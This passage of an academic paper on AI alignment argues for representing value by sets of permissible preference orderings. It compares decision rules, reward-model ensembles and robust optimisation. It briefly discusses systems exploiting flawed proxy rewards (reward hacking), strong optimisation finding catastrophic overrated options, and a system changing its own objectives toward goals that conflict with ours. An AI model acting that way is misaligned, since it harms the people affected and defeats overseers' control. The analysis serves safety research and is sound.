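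Pairwise comparisons are not always enough to recover a set of orderings. A traveller who selects every trip that is best on some permissible weighting will select both trips when offered any two of Kenya, Australia and South Africa, whether Kenya scores 45 or 55. Only offering all three together would distinguish these cases.

It also matters whether the data record who gave each answer. If the permissible weightings are the only ones people use, nobody will prefer Fiji to Botswana and also Namibia to Barbados, since no permissible weighting supports both. Researchers could discover this link by comparing each person's answers, but not from the percentage of people who chose each trip, just as one cannot recover Ana's and Ben's preferences from a range of numbers for each trip.

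Even good data may be difficult to analyse. Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that testing whether choices fit a preference becomes computationally hard once the preference is allowed to be incomplete.

### Actual and permissible disagreement

Even if researchers overcame all these problems and knew every person's preference ordering, they would still not know K. K contains the orderings people are permitted to have, and people's actual orderings may include mistakes.

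Raters might split evenly between two answers to a medical question, one accurate and the other reassuring but false. They might also make the same choices when asked again, and keep to them after a spelling mistake in the accurate answer is corrected. These answers pass every test for parity in the table above, but the accurate one is better if preferring the false one is a mistake. In that case, if K included the orderings of raters who prefer the false answer, the model would wrongly classify the two answers as on a par.

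Agreement can be just as misleading, because a survey may miss some permissible preferences. Suppose everyone surveyed gives beaches at least 60 per cent of the weight, and so prefers Australia to South Africa. If it is also permissible to give beaches only 40 per cent, and so to prefer South Africa, the trips are on a par even though nobody surveyed has that preference. A larger or more varied sample might include someone who does, but there may be permissible preferences that nobody holds. Similarly, two options that nobody can rank need not be incomparable, because leaving them unranked may be common without being required.

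The share of people who prefer an option also differs from the weight that their orderings deserve. If 90 per cent of raters prefer x to y because they grew up in the same culture, that does not make x almost better than y in Hájek and Rabinowicz's sense. The weights in their account represent how reasonable the permissible orderings are, and popularity is at most indirect evidence of that.

Actual preferences can still be good evidence when people know both options well and continue to disagree after discussion. Researchers can also exclude answers that come from inattention or false beliefs. But to decide which other preferences to exclude, they need a view about what counts as a mistake, and they can't get that from the comparisons.

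After each rater chooses x or y, researchers could ask directly whether someone who preferred the other would be making a mistake. Suppose that 95 of 100 informed raters prefer x, but all 100 say that it would be no mistake to prefer y. This would be better evidence of parity than an even split in which each half thought the other half was wrong. Raters can be mistaken about permissibility too, but their answers would at least be about whether both preferences are permissible, which determines whether x and y are on a par.

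## A set of orderings as the target for an AI system

Comparison data cannot settle which preferences are permissible, but developers still have to give an AI system some representation of which options are better than others. They usually give each option a single score, but they could instead use a single partial order or a set of permissible orderings.

### Against a single score

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) made an early case against using a reward function as the target for an AI system. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have a preferential gap between the two, which a reward function cannot represent.

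They suggest several replacements, including a vector of rewards, with a number for each kind of value, and a network that records what a person prefers about one feature given the others. They also suggest giving each option an interval of utilities, but a separate range for each option cannot represent even four trips and two bonuses. They require any replacement to be compact, because a list of comparisons between all possible futures would be too long to store and would give little guidance about new situations. A set of orderings can meet this condition if a few features and a range of weights generate it.

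Wang argues that the problem is optimisation itself. A self-driving car typically chooses its path by minimising a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are ethically correct. Even if all ethicists agreed that no exact weights were correct, and that some choices were therefore hard, the car would still calculate a single best path.

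The main alternative is to list the Pareto-optimal options, those that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Wang points out that this list is far too long. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on it, because each is ahead in one respect. The list also does not distinguish options a person is indifferent between from options she cannot compare.

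This is a good objection to Pareto optimality but not to partial orders in general. A partial order by betterness would rank preventing the Holocaust above the cake, and it can record separately which options are equally good. So Wang's argument counts against the single score and the bare list of objectives, but it does not yet give a reason to prefer a set of orderings to one partial order.

### Several reward functions instead of one

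Wang's own remedy, which he explores only conceptually, is close to the class K. The system contains several reward models that give the objectives slightly different weights. If they all score Lisbon above Barcelona, the system prefers Lisbon, and if they all score the two equally, it is indifferent. If their rankings differ, it classifies the choice as hard. A small improvement to one city need not make the rankings agree, so the system passes the small-improvement test. Since each reward model scores every option, this version of K has no gaps, and it can represent parity but not incomparability.

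Some sets of orderings in this literature are not versions of K. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents values by a set of orderings of behaviour, but each ordering reflects a single value, as in Sen's approach. If betterness required unanimity among these orderings, the Holocaust and the cake would again be unranked. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models one person as having several priorities, each with its own complete ordering and weight, but it evaluates options by the weighted sum of their utilities and so returns to a single score.

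Benavoli and colleagues consider a robot that assists a person with two utility functions. The robot can carry out a new plan at once, leave things as they are, or defer to her, in which case she accepts the new plan only if it is better. Each action's payoff is a pair of numbers, one for each function. They prove that if she makes no mistakes, no other action dominates deferring, even when the robot is certain about her utilities. Their earlier result, that a robot certain of what she wants may do best by never deferring, depended on forcing her to choose between options she could not compare.

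The new result is weaker than it may seem. Plans A and B from the earlier example score (10, 0) and (0, 10) on two values. Suppose that B is already in place, the robot proposes A, and her two utility functions are the two values. If the robot defers, she keeps B and the payoff is (0, 10), whereas if it acts at once the payoff is (10, 0), so neither action dominates the other. Benavoli and colleagues hold that the robot remains undecided in such cases and takes no action, but that is an additional rule. Without it, a robot free to take any undominated action could impose A on her without asking.

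### What a system could do with the extra information

With a set of orderings, a system can distinguish cases where a preference is optional from cases where no preference is fitting. Suppose an assistant has to choose between two options for a user. If the options are on a par, it can ask her which she prefers and act on the answer. If they are incomparable, any preference she reported would be a mistake, so there is no point in asking. A partial order can't make this distinction, because it leaves the options unranked in both cases. But clear examples of incomparability are hard to find, so the distinction may not matter often.

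Linked preferences matter more because a system can learn from them. Suppose a user says she prefers Fiji to Botswana. On the earlier scores, this reveals enough about her weighting for the system to infer that she also prefers Barbados to Namibia and Australia to South Africa. A partial order supports neither inference. Links also help when several copies of a system share a task, such as booking holidays for successive years. If all the copies follow the same permissible ordering, they can avoid choices that are individually permissible but add up to a loss.

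If the set contains utility functions and not just orderings, it also ranks more gambles than a partial order of the plans does. For example, it can rank the fair toss between plans A and B above C, which the partial order cannot. This is a large advantage for an AI agent, since it can rarely be certain what its actions will lead to. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), the requirement that all utility functions agree applies to a social planner as well as to individuals.

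### Reasons to settle for a partial order

A partial order requires less information than a set of orderings. With 100 options, there are 4,950 pairs to judge, and transitivity settles many of them. To learn which orderings are permissible, developers also have to ask about larger menus, and there are 161,700 menus of three options. Describing the options by weighted features makes the task manageable, but developers then have to defend the weights.

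An agent may also have no obligation beyond avoiding an option when a better one is available. If two options are on a par, choosing either is no mistake. A system that met this obligation would then make no mistake about value in any single choice, and developers could select among the remaining options by convenience or let the user decide. Plan C is the main difficulty for this argument, because a system that chose it on someone's behalf would choose something she could not reasonably want most.

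The choice between a set of orderings and a partial order matters more for some jobs than for others. If a program only has to remove the worse options from a list before a person chooses, a partial order is enough. An agent that makes many choices with uncertain results needs some of the information that a partial order omits. If a user's ordering is known and permissible, an assistant usually needs neither target because it can follow that ordering.

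Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to all preference orderings, and so to all three targets. An ordering records that someone ranks one thing above another but not why. The ordering is the same whether she puts her career before her relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which would include the reasons behind a ranking and help a system apply them to new cases, though they describe this work as still mostly theoretical.

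Defenders of K can reply that it excludes mistaken preferences, but one cannot tell from the orderings which preferences are mistaken. The objection about new cases also holds for a bare list of orderings, which does not rank options missing from it. The objection is weaker against a set generated by features and weights, because one can score a new trip for beaches and wildlife and see where it ranks under each weighting.

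### Rules for using the set

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that keeping several objectives only postpones the problem. When the system acts, it must weight the objectives, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. In Spizzirri's view, weighting them brings back the common measure that value pluralists reject, picking arbitrarily means giving up the claim to be acting on human values, and asking a person every time is impractical.

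If value relations depend on permissible preferences, this is too pessimistic. Following one permissible weighting is no mistake, even though other weightings are just as good. A system that picks between A and B may be choosing arbitrarily, but the set has already excluded many other options. Spizzirri is right, however, that a set of orderings does not yet determine an action. It needs a rule, and different rules give different results. Here are five of them, applied to the three plans with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 on the first value:

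| Rule | Choice among A, B and C | Choice if a fair toss between A and B is available |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal | A, B or C | A, B or the toss |
| Top in some ordering | A or B | A, B or the toss |
| Highest average score over evenly spread weights | A or B | A, B or the toss |
| Highest worst score | C | the toss |
| At least 4 points on every weighting | C | C or the toss |

Plan C never comes first in any ordering. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) treats this as a general defect of weighted sums, which cannot rank first any option that lies below a straight line between two others, whatever the weights. This is no loss for a single person, but a group may want C as a compromise.

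The worst-score rule selects C from the three plans because C never scores below 4.5, while A and B can each score as little as 3. If the toss is also available and the rule compares expected scores, it selects the toss, which has an expected score of 5 on every weighting. But after the coin lands, the resulting plan again scores 3 on someone's weighting. Whether a lottery can replace a compromise therefore depends on whether the rule applies before or after the toss.

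In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use the worst-score rule to train AI systems. They start with a proxy, which is an imperfect reward that developers can compute, and a reference policy, which is an existing way of behaving. Their set contains every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy in the situations that the reference policy visits. The system learns to maximise its expected score under whichever function in the set scores its behaviour lowest. In five test environments, this gave higher worst-case scores than an earlier method that used only the proxy and penalised departures from the reference policy. The lower the assumed correlation, the more cautious the system is and the less closely it follows the proxy.

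Others combine the functions less drastically. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study ensembles of reward models for training language models. They derive one formula that includes both the average and the worst score as limiting cases:

- effective score = −β × ln(average of e^(−score/β))

If β is very large, the effective score is close to the average, and as β approaches zero it approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. If the ensemble has one function for each of the weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, plan A has a higher effective score than plan C when β is above about 2.5, and a lower one below that. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula gives a third common rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues also explain that using the worst score sometimes does less well in experiments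 than using the average because it discards everything except the minimum, which is a poor guide when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

These methods were built for uncertainty about one correct reward function. When reward models disagree about an answer, at least one of them is wrong and the system may exploit the error, so caution makes sense. Permissible orderings can disagree without any of them being wrong, and Wang distinguishes his ensemble from robust optimisation on this ground. Maximising the worst score then needs some other justification, such as fairness to people with different weightings.

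The worst-score rule also assumes that scores from different functions are comparable. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 points to every score from one reward model changes none of its predictions. But if we do this to the function that gives the first value a weight of 0.7, its scores for A, B and C become 12, 8 and 9.5. The worst score for B rises from 3 to 5, and the rule selects B instead of C, although every function ranks the plans and all gambles between them as before. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring all the functions in the set to have the same average and spread under the reference policy, but this is a convention, and nothing in K supports it over other conventions.

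A rule with thresholds does not need a common scale. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), each party accepts a lottery if the expected utility for that party reaches its own minimum, and the aim is to find a lottery that everyone accepts. If one party's scores all rise by 5 points, its minimum rises by 5 too, and it accepts the same lotteries as before. But someone has to set the minimums, and if they are too high, no option passes. With a minimum of 5.5 on every weighting, the system could choose neither a plan nor the toss.

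Wang lists three things a system could do when it recognises a hard choice: hand it to a person, pick at random, or resolve it by changing its own objectives. A self-driving car often has no time to ask a person. Changing objectives is closer to what people do when they deliberate, but Wang doubts that any current system can do this the way people do, and warns that a system that could might also adopt goals that conflict with ours. A more modest possibility is to pick one ordering from K at random and then keep to it. Wang would still count this as picking, but it avoids the losses that come from choosing by different weightings at different times.

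Sometimes the system can avoid the choice. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) considers an agent that must choose between options favoured by different values and can examine them more closely. It may discover, say, a version of plan A that scores 11 on both values and would be better than A, B and C on every weighting. Such a plan may not exist, but the system can search for one without deciding on the weights.

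### Wrongly admitted and wrongly omitted orderings

Any set of orderings that developers build will contain mistakes. Adding an ordering can only remove claims that one option is better than another, so a set that wrongly omits one may leave too many such claims in place. A larger set may still not be the more cautious choice, because a wrongly included ordering can permit an extreme option.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how. Two trains approach a junction with two switches. The best outcome is for both trains to go straight. If only one turns, there is a delay, and if both turn, they crash. In the table, the first and last columns of scores come from the example, and the middle column shows the scores of an imaginary second person who disagrees about which delay is worse.

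| Setting | First permissible function | Second permissible function | Wrongly admitted function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

With only the two permissible functions, going straight is better than everything else, and either delay is better than the crash. Adding the third function, which is wrong, leaves nothing better than the crash, so the crash becomes maximal. It is also top in some ordering. The wrong function agrees with the first permissible one about three of the four settings, but its single mistake is enough to make the crash maximal.

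Strong optimisation makes such mistakes dangerous, because a powerful system will find the option that its function overrates most. Cross and colleagues study a test that compares a system's value function with the human one and tolerates errors on a fixed share of possible states. They prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic function can pass whenever the test tolerates even one wrong state. For example, a junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings, so a function could be right about 99.9 per cent of them and still lead the system to choose the worst one.

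A larger set is more likely to contain such an error. Suppose that each of 100 functions has an independent 1 per cent chance of ranking some disaster highest. There is then a 63 per cent chance that at least one does so, in which case the rule "top in some ordering" permits a disaster. The chance that the system brings one about depends on how it chooses among the permitted options. If it picks a function at random and follows it, the chance is 1 per cent, the same as with a single function of that quality. If it picks the permitted option that uses the fewest resources, and disasters use fewer than other options, the chance is 63 per cent.

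A partial order that developers judge pair by pair is more robust here than a set of orderings. The crash becomes maximal only if they miss all three claims that another setting is better, whereas one bad ordering in the set removes all three at once.

Under the worst-score rule, the system still lets both trains go straight, because the crash scores 0 under both permissible functions. But if another wrongly admitted function gave the four settings scores of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, going straight would have a worst score of 0, and the rule would select turning train 1, which both permissible functions rank below going straight. That would cause a needless delay but not a disaster. Without limits on the scores, a wrongly admitted function that gave −1 to everything except the crash would leave the crash with the highest worst score, and the rule would select it.

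Leaving out a permissible ordering can make the system rank options that are on a par. Suppose that developers include only weights from 0.6 to 0.7 on the first value, although weights down to 0.3 are permissible. Plan A now scores at least 6, C scores 4.5 and B scores at most 4, so the system treats A as better than C and C as better than B, although all three are on a par. Under the rule "top in some ordering", it chooses A. That choice is still permissible, because every ordering in the smaller set is also in the full set. The harm is to people who prefer B, because the system treats them as mistaken.

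The same omission undermines the worst-score rule. By the system's calculation, A scores at least 6, but on the missing weight of 0.3 it scores only 3, less than C would have. The guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove likewise assumes that the true reward function is in the set. It also covers only behaviour that stays within situations the reference policy visits, because outside them nothing limits how low the true reward might be.

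A large set of orderings is safer than a small one if the system acts only when all orderings agree and otherwise asks a person. If the set includes the function that favours the crash, the system asks before letting the trains go straight, which is harmless if someone has time to answer. If an ordering is missing, the system may act without asking when people could reasonably disagree.

| Rule | Effect of a wrongly admitted ordering | Effect of a wrongly omitted ordering |
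|---|---|---|
| Choose anything maximal or top in some ordering | may permit a disaster | excludes acceptable options |
| Choose the highest worst score | may exclude the best option | may choose something that the missing function scores very low |
| Act on agreement, otherwise ask | needless questions or delay | acts without asking |

Under the rules in the first row, wrongly admitting an ordering is usually worse than wrongly omitting one, and the reverse is usually true under the other rules. Developers could therefore use a small set of clearly permissible orderings to determine which options the system may choose, and a larger set that also includes doubtful orderings to determine when it has to ask. At the junction, the crash would never be eligible, because neither clearly permissible function ranks it highest.

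Using two sets of orderings does not help if every ordering contains the same error. Reward models that developers fit to the same ratings may share their errors, and if all of them leave out safety, they will all rank an unsafe option highest. Cross and colleagues discuss an earlier model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which, under certain conditions, strong optimisation leads to catastrophe whenever the system's value function omits a single attribute that people care about.

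Developers can exclude some errors in advance by requiring every ordering to respect a fixed priority. Benavoli and colleagues propose this for shutdown commands. The system first compares options by whether they comply with the command, and compares them by task performance only if they are equal on compliance, so success at the task can't make up for disobedience. The method suits shutdown because the command is clear. A similar priority for "do not kill", if applied strictly, might prevent a robot from ever driving a car, since driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident.

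For disasters that nobody has listed, Cross and colleagues recommend limiting how hard the system optimises. One method is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of the options, such as the best tenth, rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. With 1,024 switch settings and one overrated disaster, an ordinary optimiser chooses the disaster every time, while the quantilizer chooses it about once in a hundred. However, the quantilizer also usually misses the best setting, and at a junction with only four settings, the best tenth would contain only the disaster.
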